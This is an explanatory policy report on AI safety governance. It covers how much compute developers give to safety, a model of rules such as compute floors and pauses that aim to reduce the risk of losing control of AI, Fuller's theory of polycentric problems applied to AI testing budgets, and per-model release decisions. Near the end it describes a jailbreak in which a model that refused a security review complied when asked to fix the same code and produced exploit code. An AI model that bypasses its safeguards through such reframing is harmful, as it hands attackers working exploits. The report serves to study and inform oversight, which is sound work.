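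Spending is an imperfect measure of priorities. The extra €200,000 for cyberattack may mean only that simulated networks cost more than workshops, and a government that spends little on a harm may think another agency is dealing with it. Even the spending is unknown for Britain and the United States. Both could publish the share of staff time that goes to each harm without revealing any test questions.

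## How much compute should go to safety?

Public testers use very little of the world's AI compute. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. One per cent of that quarter's spending would cover about 70% of the British institute's annual budget. A regulator could therefore add more to safety work by redirecting a few per cent of developers' compute than by buying its own.

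The safety compute share is the fraction of a developer's or a country's AI compute that goes to safety work. Nobody can yet say what it should be, because nobody has measured how much protection a unit of safety research provides. A mathematical model from October 2026 suggests that a large share could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, especially if developers also build stronger AI systems more slowly.

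### What a regulator can measure

Developers use compute in four main ways:

- Serving customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other work.
- Capability research, which means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods.
- Safety research, such as making models pursue the goals their developers intend and working out what happens inside them.
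- Running tests. Gan counts this as safety research, but outside testers can do it too.

Total compute is fairly easy to see, because it depends on specialised chips and large data centres. According to research that Gan cites, chip monitoring could verify rules on large training runs, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But that doesn't show which of the four uses the compute serves, because a simulated cyberattack and a customer's coding job both run a finished model, and safety researchers sometimes train models. To measure the safety share, a regulator has to know what the work is for, which usually means relying on the developer's records.

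Those records may be poor. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and told investors that it plans the total instead of tracking each workload.

### Published shares and past pledges

Compute allocation is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week and relies on best-effort labels. Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute was lower, perhaps 4%, because the company also uses compute to serve customers.

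Figures for other developers are less useful. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but the estimates don't separate safety from capability research.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. This was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI's compute grew. If that compute doubled every year, the pledge would equal 5% of the total after two years. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

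Also in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in *Science* that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although a budget covers salaries as well as compute. Any legal requirement would have to define what counts as safety and which total the percentage applies to.

### A model of slower development

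*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one developer during a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

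The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its chance of happening in a given month, if it has not happened already, is roughly

(h + k × speed of progress) × exp(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger of having a model of the current capability in use, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, both before any protection from safety research. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later danger. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h. It doesn't change the total danger from the steps before that protection, but it gives safety researchers more time to build up S.

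Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and giving safety all the compute makes learning 2.7 times as fast as it is at 5%.

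Gan compares six rules in ten versions of the safety technology. The versions differ in several ways, including how productive safety research is, whether its results still work on stronger models, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75% in every version. The safety floor causes no delay, and each of the other five rules delays progress by at most 12 months.

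| Rule | What the developer must do | Fall in probability, main version | Range over ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares to safety and to customers, leaving little for capability research | 59 points | 15 to 71 |
| Pause with safety | Stop capability research and move its compute to safety | 55 points | 21 to 68 |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety | 29 points | 7 to 44 |
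| Pause for customers | Stop both kinds of research and serve customers | 12 points | 6 to 17 |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly danger would pass a limit | 10 points | A rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |
| Older research model | Do capability research with a model from many months earlier | 7 points | A rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |

The compute floors do best in the main version, partly because they raise safety's share of compute and partly because they cut capability research. Safety gets 25% of compute, capability research falls from 50% to under 8%, and customers get the rest. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months instead of 18. By the end, safety knowledge has reduced the danger by a factor of about 65, compared with about 5 at full speed. A regulator who required more safety compute but left capability research alone would get a result closer to that of the safety floor,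 which reduces the probability by about half as much as the compute floors do.

The pause that moves the freed compute to safety cuts the probability more than four times as much as the pause that gives it to customers.

### Promising a date or a level of risk

A regulator may want to promise that the monthly danger will stay below a limit and that development will not fall too far behind, since a rival could otherwise overtake the developer. According to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the closest rival could catch up in roughly a year if the leading developers stopped work.

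It is easier to keep a promise about dates or a promise about risk than to keep both. If a rule fixes how compute is divided, the dates don't depend on how productive safety research turns out to be, but the risk does. A risk ceiling limits the risk, but the dates then depend on that productivity. If safety research is half as productive as Gan's main version assumes, the developer has to delay by 25 months instead of 12 to stay under the ceiling. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay is 52 months.

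Both promises are impossible to keep if safety research is too slow. In the main version, the ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three leading companies together. Without safety knowledge, the danger from just having the final model in use would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute in safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted 12. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months would be too short under any rule.

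Gan describes a plan that can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, the developer puts all its compute into safety. Its total compute quadruples meanwhile, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development using an eighth of its compute for capability research, instead of half, and the rest for safety. Under this plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8% if productivity is at that minimum and 2% if it is at the assumed level.

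Under this plan, customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, the version of the plan with the smallest loss takes away 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over the first two. It is unknown whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57% and 69%.

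Better evidence about safety research is therefore very valuable, because it could show a regulator that a promise can't be kept, or allow a plan that needs much less compute.

A ceiling on monthly risk can also leave the total risk high. A risk just under 4.9% a month for 30 months would still add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. When safety research is weak, a ceiling can even make the total risk higher than it would be at full speed, because the developer spends many more months with dangerous models in use.

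### How far to trust the results

Both the 75% probability and the estimate Gan uses to derive the productivity of safety research are judgments from the AI Futures Project. Surveys of AI researchers report much lower median estimates of 5% to 10% for similar outcomes, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A lower starting probability wouldn't change the 57% and 69% limits, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with it, but it would leave far less risk for any rule to remove. The comparison between rules is more useful than the number of percentage points each one saves.

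Even that comparison is uncertain if safety research achieves very little. If it achieves nothing, the compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because slower progress only prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and that the regulator can see whether it does. Suppose a developer under the compute floors uses a fifth of its safety compute for capability research but reports it as safety compute. Safety then gets 20% of compute instead of 25%, and capability research gets about 13% instead of 8%. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period shrinks from 30 months to about 26.5, so the developer avoids more than a quarter of the intended delay.

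Honest labels don't solve the whole problem, because some safety research makes models more capable. One of the ten versions assumes that a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. The compute floors still cut the probability by 59 percentage points in that version, but only because Gan adjusts them to preserve the 12-month delay. A regulator who didn't know about the overlap couldn't make that adjustment.

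The AI Futures Project wants safety research to count towards the minimum only if developers share it openly, which would help outsiders spot work falsely labelled as safety research. Developers may resist sharing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable and would also apply to some safety research.

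A developer could also get around a limit on its capability share by buying more chips. With 6.5 times as much compute, a share of under 8% would support as much capability research as 50% did before. The model excludes this possibility because its total compute grows at the same rate under every rule.

### Who should give up the compute?

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. In the paper on funding, Gan compares the two options by how much risk each removes for the same loss of service to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when development ends.

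In the main scenario, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more danger than moving a unit from customers. But if customers could use all the compute that becomes free at the end, they would lose more when the unit comes from capability research, so customers should give up the compute. If they couldn't use it, capability research should contribute as well.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on the share of compute that capability research already uses. If that share is above about 64%, cutting capability research causes so little delay that it is the better source either way. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This suggests that its extra safety compute should come from capability research, although the 73% includes free users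 and other internal work, so the research share could be below 64%.

Timing matters almost as much as the amount. If customers gave up 11.5% of the value of their service during the takeoff period, the developer could devote a constant 14.8% of its compute to safety, which would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss of service, the developer could instead start with more than a third of its compute on safety and lower the share in stages, returning to 5% around month 15 of 18. This would cut the probability further, to 51%, because early discoveries protect every later model. A law that required the same percentage every year would not achieve this further reduction.

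Developers are unlikely to make such changes alone, because each gains by being ahead but bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that ending the contest for commercial leadership would remove most of the extra risk that comes from racing instead of following a common rule. It would remove more than 90% of that extra risk if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised the White House that they would monitor their models and let independent auditors check their controls, but their accord sets no speed limit and no minimum for safety compute.

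### What each policy does to the division among harms

A required safety share doesn't specify which harms developers should study. A developer could double its share from 6% to 12% and spend the whole increase on making models follow instructions, which also improves its products, without doing any more work on pathogens. Regulators can't determine from Gan's results how to divide the compute, because the only catastrophe in the model is loss of control.

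Measuring safety work in compute also favours work on harms whose tests need a lot of compute. A developer could reach a compute target more easily by running more hacking tests than by recruiting novices for a laboratory study. Separate compute minimums for each harm would have the same problem, so a regulator who wants more work on biology should probably require spending or staff instead.

Requiring developers to publish the split would help. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that a company might let an AI system divide its limited red-teaming effort among risks, as long as the system explains its choices and a person approves any very large shift. A regulator could ask for the same explanation when people divide the effort themselves.

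Public compute lets a testing body choose which harms to test for, including ones that developers have little commercial reason to study. It is most useful for testing open-weight models and developing new tests. Closed models normally run on chips the developer controls, so public machines can't run them unless the developer hands over the model. A regulator could instead require developers to give outside testers a set amount of free use of closed models. This would cost developers little, since even the British institute's hardest hacking simulation cost a few hundred dollars per run.

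Limits on training affect every harm that would come from a stronger model, and large training runs are easier to monitor than the purpose of research. Longer gaps between models would also give testers time for simulations that take months to build. But a limit on training does little about fraud or discrimination involving models already on sale. Those harms could grow if developers use the freed compute to serve more customers.

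If Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* is right, a rule that applies only to the leading developers would also fail to cover most AI compute. That may be acceptable for loss of control, which depends mainly on the most capable models. It is a larger gap for fraud, since criminals can use cheaper models that run on other companies' chips.

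## What separates a two-party dispute from an allocation problem?

If the EU fines a developer for withholding documents, the developer can challenge the fine in court. Both sides present evidence, and the judges decide whether the developer broke the law. A court would have much more trouble deciding how many days a testing body should spend on pathogens, because any answer changes how much time is left for cyberattacks, fraud and all the other harms.

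The argument over the documents is a two-party dispute, which a court can settle by deciding one side's claim against the other. Dividing the testing days is a polycentric problem, in which settling any one part changes the right answer for many other parts. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller developed the distinction. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he asks which tasks are inherently unsuited to adjudication, the process of deciding a question by hearing proofs and reasoned arguments from the affected parties. He had circulated a first version at Harvard Law School in 1957, so some critics replied before publication.

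### What a hearing guarantees

Fuller defines adjudication by how people take part in it. Citizens take part in an election by voting, traders take part in a contract by agreeing to it, and the parties to a lawsuit take part by presenting proofs and arguments to someone who has to listen. People also argue during elections, but voters, unlike judges, don't have to listen.

The parties can influence the result only by arguing, so the judge has to give a decision that argument can justify. A farmer can swap potatoes for onions simply because he wants onions, but a judge needs a reason that would also hold for other people in the same position. Fuller similarly contrasts saying "Give me that!" with claiming a right to the thing. Only someone who claims a right appeals to a principle that a third person could use to test the claim.

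Fuller therefore identifies unsuitable tasks by asking whether the affected people could still take part meaningfully, through proofs and arguments, if a court took on the task.

### Tasks that defeat a hearing

One of Fuller's examples is a collection of paintings that a wealthy woman left to two museums "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get which painting. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither museum can argue properly for any painting until it knows who will get the others. The problem is polycentric even though it involves only two parties. A dispute is "two-party" in the legal sense when a judge can settle it by accepting or rejecting a single claim.

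Choosing positions for a football team is similar. Making Jones the quarterback instead of the left end changes the best positions for the other ten players.

Fuller also imagines a socialist country in which courts set all prices. A higher price for aluminium would change the demand for dozens of kinds of steel and plastic, and each of those changes would have effects of its own. Fuller thinks the number of people affected is a less fundamental difficulty than identifying them. A rise of three cents might affect different people from a rise of four cents, so the court could not know whom to hear until it had chosen the price.

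He compares such problems to a spider web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard does not simply double each change, because a weak strand may snap. The problems are "polycentric", meaning many-centred, because each crossing of strands is a separate centre of tension.

### The railway crossing

Fuller's most useful example looks like an ordinary lawsuit. Someone injured at a railway crossing sues the railway, and the court finds the railway negligent for not building an underpass there. If nothing distinguishes this crossing from the others on the line, the same reasoning requires an underpass at every one of them. But construction also kills people, for example in blasting accidents. Fuller points out that building underpasses along the whole line could cause more deaths than relying on "Stop, Look & Listen" signs.

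Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line has 500 similar crossings. Each crossing with only a sign has a 3% chance of a death over the coming decades, and building each underpass has a 5% chance of killing a worker. Keeping the signs would lead to about 15 deaths, and building all the underpasses would lead to about 25. The court sees only one injured person and one underpass, which the workers will probably finish without a death. Nothing that happens at that crossing afterwards is likely to show that building the underpass was a mistake.

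The lawsuit also leaves out the workers who would build the other 499 underpasses, and the injured person has no reason to speak for them. The railway would have to pay for the underpasses, so it has a reason to mention the rest of the line, and a modern court might well accept its statistics as evidence. Even then, the court in a simple injury case decides only whether the railway was negligent at this crossing. If some crossings were more dangerous than others, the best plan might be to build underpasses at the ten worst and put gates at the next hundred, but neither side has asked for that.

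Chance also determines which crossing the court considers, because the case depends on someone happening to be hurt there and deciding to sue. OSHA's inspection programme had a milder version of this problem when it selected workplaces by their injuries in a single year.

### A matter of degree

Fuller believes that almost all the problems courts resolve have some hidden polycentric elements, and that a case passes the proper limits of adjudication only when those elements become "significant and predominant". He gives no way to measure this, so two judges could accept his theory and still disagree about whether a particular case passes those limits.

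Courts can also correct themselves over a series of cases. If a second lawsuit reveals the cost of building underpasses everywhere, the judge can limit the earlier ruling to crossings where drivers can't see the train coming. Fuller thinks this flexible use of precedent lets courts absorb many hidden polycentric elements. Judges who apply earlier rulings literally lose some of this ability, so they should decide a narrower range of disputes. But flexibility helps only if the second case arrives in time. If the railway responds to the first ruling by starting work on all 500 underpasses, many of the deaths could occur before another judge considers the question.

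Fuller thinks only managerial direction and contract are suitable for problems that are too polycentric for courts. A football coach can choose the whole team at once and rearrange it at half-time without hearing each player's case. The two museums can trade paintings until neither wants another swap, and one museum's lawyer told the judge that the museums were good friends and would work it out. But a manager may be biased or mistaken, and people who strike a bargain may ignore its effects on everyone else.

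### Do courts really handle these problems badly?

In *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994), John Allison describes Fuller's theory as influential in England and North America, but argues that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller recognised, at least in public administration. If Allison is right, a strict reading of Fuller would rule out much of what courts and tribunals already do when they review officials' decisions.

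Theil (2015) takes this objection further in *Polycentricity*. Legislatures and markets also cause unintended effects, rely on guesses about facts and leave out people their decisions affect. Theil asks why lawyers use Fuller's argument against human rights and environmental cases but not against tax or private law cases. Jeff King's 2008 article *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* made a similar point about tax.

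Theil's best example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. The case formally concerned a few children, but it affected every state that segregated its schools. Fuller's alternatives had already failed the children's families. The families had little power to bargain, and many segregated states made it hard for black citizens to vote, so the legislatures did not represent them equally.

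*Brown* is good evidence against keeping courts out of every problem with wide effects, but weaker evidence that courts can divide a budget. The judges could use the principle of equal treatment to decide whether segregation was lawful, whatever the consequences for school timetables. Reorganising the schools afterwards was much more polycentric, because moving pupils into one school takes them out of another, and courts found that part harder.

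*The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976) describes the traditional lawsuit as a contest between two opposed sides over past events. The loser pays for the harm or does some definite act, and the court's involvement ends. By the 1970s, however, many cases in US federal courts had numerous parties. The judge brought in outside experts, and the parties negotiated a remedy that the court might supervise for years. Chayes gives the fullest defence of judges who take on such cases, though he calls the results of school desegregation "at best mixed".

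In one of these cases, individuals and community groups sued over police brutality in Philadelphia. The trial judge heard evidence about more than 40 incidents and concluded they were not isolated. He ordered the city's police officials to draft a better procedure for handling complaints, and the two sides negotiated one. The Supreme Court overturned the order. It accepted that 19 of the incidents had violated constitutional rights but appeared to treat them as separate claims against individual officers. Chayes thought separate lawsuits would do almost nothing about widespread low-level violence.

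Chayes lists several advantages of courts over other institutions. Opposing parties have strong reasons to find information and to challenge what the other side presents. A judge can appoint someone to represent an absent group and can revise an order as its effects become clear. Judges have to respond to a complaint, whereas a legislature can ignore it. Chayes admits that poor and unorganised people may still go unheard, but he doubts they would do better elsewhere.

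He also concedes that when an order requires a lot of money, a court "has little basis for evaluating competing claims on the public purse". This concession matters more than the advantages for a testing body, because its whole budget is subject to competing claims. Owen Fiss gave courts a larger role in *The Forms of Justice* (1979), arguing that their main task is to give meaning to public values such as equality, and that settling disputes is secondary. His argument gives a judge good reason to reform an unconstitutional prison, but it helps much less with choosing whether to spend another day of testing on pathogens or on cyberattacks, because both protect people's lives and no constitutional value ranks one above the other.

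Judges can reduce the difficulty by deciding less. King's later book, *Judging Social Rights* (2012), recommends that they proceed in small steps. In the *Urgenda* case of 2015, which Theil also discusses, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. The judges let the government choose the measures, such as restricting traffic or replacing power stations. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. A court may be able to decide that an authority is doing too little about a danger even if it can't decide how the authority should divide its resources.

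### Broadcast licences, from hearings to auctions

American broadcast licensing allows a more direct test of Fuller's claim. For decades, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held hearings to choose among applicants, and it later switched to auctions. Fuller had cited the hearings as an example of a task unsuited to adjudication. Botein (1972), in *Comparative Broadcast Licensing Procedures and the Rule of Law*, objected that Fuller had never tested this criticism against the FCC's practice.

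The most important early ruling was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945). In March 1944, the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kHz. Two months later, Ashbacker asked to switch its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". It granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and offered Ashbacker one the same day.

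The Supreme Court ruled that when two genuine applications exclude each other, the FCC can't grant one without hearing both. At its hearing, Ashbacker would have had to displace Fetzer, which now held the permit, or show that the two could share a frequency, which the FCC had already found impossible.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He agreed that the FCC should give Ashbacker a fairer hearing, but not that it always had to hear rival applicants together. He thought procedures designed to protect private rights in court may not suit an agency that serves the public interest. The ruling changed the agency's practice. According to figures in Frankfurter's dissent, the FCC had granted 22 conflicting applications without a hearing and 14 after one in fiscal years 1941 to 1945.

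Hearing rival applicants together lets a regulator consider part of a polycentric problem. The FCC can compare Grand Rapids with Muskegon instead of considering each alone. But the law also requires it to distribute stations fairly among states and communities, and a town with no applicant has nobody at the hearing to explain how the choice would affect it.

The hearings also needed a standard for deciding which applicant was better. From 1965, the FCC gave great weight to whether a station's owners promised to help manage it. It reasoned that owners who were present would have stronger incentives to run the station well, more interest in it and better information about the community.

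Applicants adapted to the standard. In a 1992 ruling, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed some of the odd arrangements that resulted, including wealthy retirees who promised to move to small summer towns in Delaware and work at the station. Susan Bechtel, an applicant in Delaware, refused to make such a promise, lost the licence and challenged the policy. In *Bechtel v. F.C.C.* (1993), the same court found the preference arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

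The hearings could also be extremely slow. The contest for one Boston television channel lasted 16 years. *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings* describes a traditional complaint that American agencies relied too much on slow, repetitive case-by-case hearings and should make more general rules.

In 1997, Congress required the FCC to auction most broadcast licences when granting one application would rule out another. According to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, the FCC said applicants waited an average of 720 days for a decision in a comparative hearing, 412 days in a lottery and 233 days in an auction. The comparison is rough because the FCC didn't adopt its broadcast auction rules until 1998, so these auctions were probably for other kinds of licence. The GAO also found auctions quicker, cheaper and more transparent than the earlier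 methods.

An auction is close to Fuller's method of contract, because bidders reveal what a licence is worth to them by what they will pay. But the regulator may still have to make some decisions about particular applicants, as in the D.C. Circuit case *Alvin Lou Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009). Two companies wanted to open AM stations in the Las Vegas area, and a third applicant wanted one in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The FCC's staff found that only one of the three stations could operate and that Las Vegas had the stronger claim, so they arranged an auction between the two Las Vegas applicants.

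One of them, Alvin Lou Media, complained that its rival's station would cause illegal interference. The FCC planned to check this in detail only if the rival won the auction. Alvin Lou Media refused to bid, and the rival won as the only bidder, but the rival's application was later dismissed. The court upheld the procedure but acknowledged its shortcomings. By then, the FCC had proposed doing more technical checks before future auctions.

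Someone also has to decide what each band of frequencies is for before anyone can bid. An auction can't make that decision, so it takes managerial direction. In 2025, Congress ordered the government to find another 800 megahertz to auction. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission’s Spectrum Auction Authority* warns that much of the spectrum under consideration already has users, and that moving them to other bands is often complex.

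The history supports a modest version of Fuller's claim. The FCC awarded licences through hearings, so the task was not impossible. But the hearings were slow, and because the FCC needed a standard that applicants could argue about, it relied for decades on one it couldn't justify. An ordinary lawsuit then exposed the fault. A court was much better suited to deciding whether the FCC had a good reason for its policy than to deciding who should run a radio station in Delaware.

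### Two meanings of "polycentric"

Fuller took the word "polycentric" from *The Logic of Liberty* by the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. According to Swaminathan's *What the Centipede Knows*, Polanyi meant a method in which many people make separate decisions and adjust them to one another without a common plan. One of his best examples was judges developing the law case by case. Fuller therefore applied the word to problems that courts handle badly, even though Polanyi had used it for something they do well. Swaminathan calls the two uses unrelated, but Fuller's account of flexible precedent, in which each judge adjusts what earlier judges decided, is quite close to Polanyi's idea.

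Writers on AI policy often use "polycentric" in a sense nearer to Polanyi's, to describe government by many overlapping authorities. For example, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a "polycentric governance architecture" with checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and AI systems.

Having many authorities doesn't solve a polycentric problem. The American, British and European testing bodies already overlap, but each still has to divide its own testing time among competing risks. Overlap can also make their decisions more dependent on one another, as it did when the White House asked for British access to new models to be delayed.

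### Which questions about AI testing could a judge decide?

Nobody appears to have applied Fuller's theory to AI testing budgets in published work, so the comparison is untested. It fits well in at least one respect, because the parts of a testing budget affect one another through shared engineers, shared tests and attackers who switch.

Suppose there are 10 units of effort to divide between harms A and B from the earlier example, and B's tests need 2 units of preparation. A group worried about a third harm asks a judge to award it some of those units. The table shows the best way to use the rest.

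| Award to the third harm | Tests for A | Preparation for B | Tests for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 units | 4.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 units | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |

An award of 2 units takes effort from both A and B. An award of 3 leaves too little to make B's tests worth preparing, so the best plan drops them, and A ends up with more than it had at the start. A's team would therefore oppose an award of 2 units but welcome an award of 3. As with the price of aluminium, the judge can't know which side each team will be on before choosing the award.

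A planner with a spreadsheet could divide the testing time in minutes, whereas a hearing is poorly suited to the task because it decides one side's claim for or against an award. Each team can prove that the harm it studies is serious, but none can point to a principle that entitles it to the next day of testing.

Proofs and arguments are still useful for parts of the calculation. Experts could present evidence on whether a biology test detects dangerous models, and others could challenge that evidence. The planner would then use the findings to decide on the whole budget.

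Many other questions about AI testing are much closer to ordinary two-party disputes. Each row of this table pairs one with a related allocation problem.

| A judge could decide | A planner would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Did a developer withhold documents that the EU's AI Office had demanded? | Which models should the office examine this month? |
| Did a contractor deliver the tests it had promised? | How much contract money should go to manipulation? |
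| Did a tester leak a developer's trade secrets? | How many engineers should supervise testers instead of building tests? |
| Did a developer report capability research as safety research? | How much compute should go to safety? |

In a two-party dispute, a judge compares what happened with what a law or contract required. A legislature can create more questions of this kind by imposing clear duties. For example, if the law requires a developer to run a particular test before release, a court can decide whether the developer ran it. But whoever writes that law has already allocated people's time, because those who work on the test could have done something else.

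A two-party case about testing can have a hidden polycentric element, as the railway crossing case did. Suppose fraud victims sue a developer, and the court finds the developer negligent because three weeks of expert red teaming would have exposed the weakness the criminals used. If developers respond by running the same exercise on each of the next 20 models, they will need 60 weeks of work from a specialist team. Neither the victims nor the developer had much reason to tell the judge what those specialists would otherwise have tested.

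## Can release decisions made one model at a time capture trade-offs between risks?

Release decisions made one model at a time can capture some trade-offs between risks. An official deciding on one model can weigh the attacks it would help criminals carry out against the software flaws it would help defenders repair, because both effects come from the same model. Trade-offs between models are much easier to miss. They depend on the number and timing of releases and on who is free to test the models, and an official can learn little about these factors by studying one model. The court Lon Fuller described made a similar mistake when it considered a single railway crossing.

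### Reasonable decisions with a bad total

Suppose two models will share 10 units of testing effort. The tests work equally well on both (a = 0.2), but the harm at stake, V, is 50 for the first model to arrive and 100 for the second. If the testers spend 8 units on the first model, leaving 2 for the second, the formula for dividing a search effort shows that they avert 73 units of harm in total. The best split gives the first model about 3.3 units and the second 6.7, and averts 98. Someone reviewing only the first decision would have no reason to object to the 8 units, since extra testing makes any one decision better informed.

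The size of the loss depends on the order in which the models happen to arrive. If the more dangerous model had arrived first, spending 8 units on it would have averted 96 in total. A body that can't predict what is coming could save half its effort for the second model, and this would avert 95 in either order.

Limiting the risk of each release doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a regulator refuses any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and twenty models pass with a 0.9% chance each. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.991²⁰, or about 16.5%. To keep the total at 1%, the regulator would have to hold each model to about 0.05%. But if all twenty models relied on the same safeguard and would fail only when it failed, the total could be as low as 0.9%. Regulators can't tell by testing one model whether its risk is independent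 of the others'.

Regulators also have to choose whether to judge a model by its residual risk, which remains after safeguards are applied, or by its marginal risk, which its release adds to the risk from existing models and tools. Marginal risk is often the better guide to a single decision, because refusing a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But each release raises the baseline for the next one. If existing models create a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and each approved release raises that chance by a tenth of its current level, it reaches 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty.

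Judging models one at a time is also a problem when several have the same dangerous ability. If eight models can write the same attack code, withdrawing all eight might prevent a great deal of harm, even though withdrawing only one would prevent almost none. Each developer can then truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would make little difference because the other seven would still be available.

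Finally, a release decision can affect people who have no part in it. Suppose blocking a model would stop attackers from using it to do 20 units of harm. Half of that harm happens anyway because some attackers switch to another model, and defenders lose a tool that would have prevented 12 units. The block therefore increases total harm by 2 units, although an official who considered only misuse of the blocked model would count a reduction of 20.

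### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers asked it to fix the code. It identified several flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

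On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but it did not explain why these two models needed restricting (NewsTimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

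The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, who thinks the government's real goal was to block all use, including by Americans.

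Two days after the order, 54 security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to withdraw it (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, warned that action against a single model raised questions for the whole American AI industry. By 24 June someone had sued the government over the restrictions (Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether export law allowed an order aimed at the models themselves instead of at particular outputs.

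On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security problems, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

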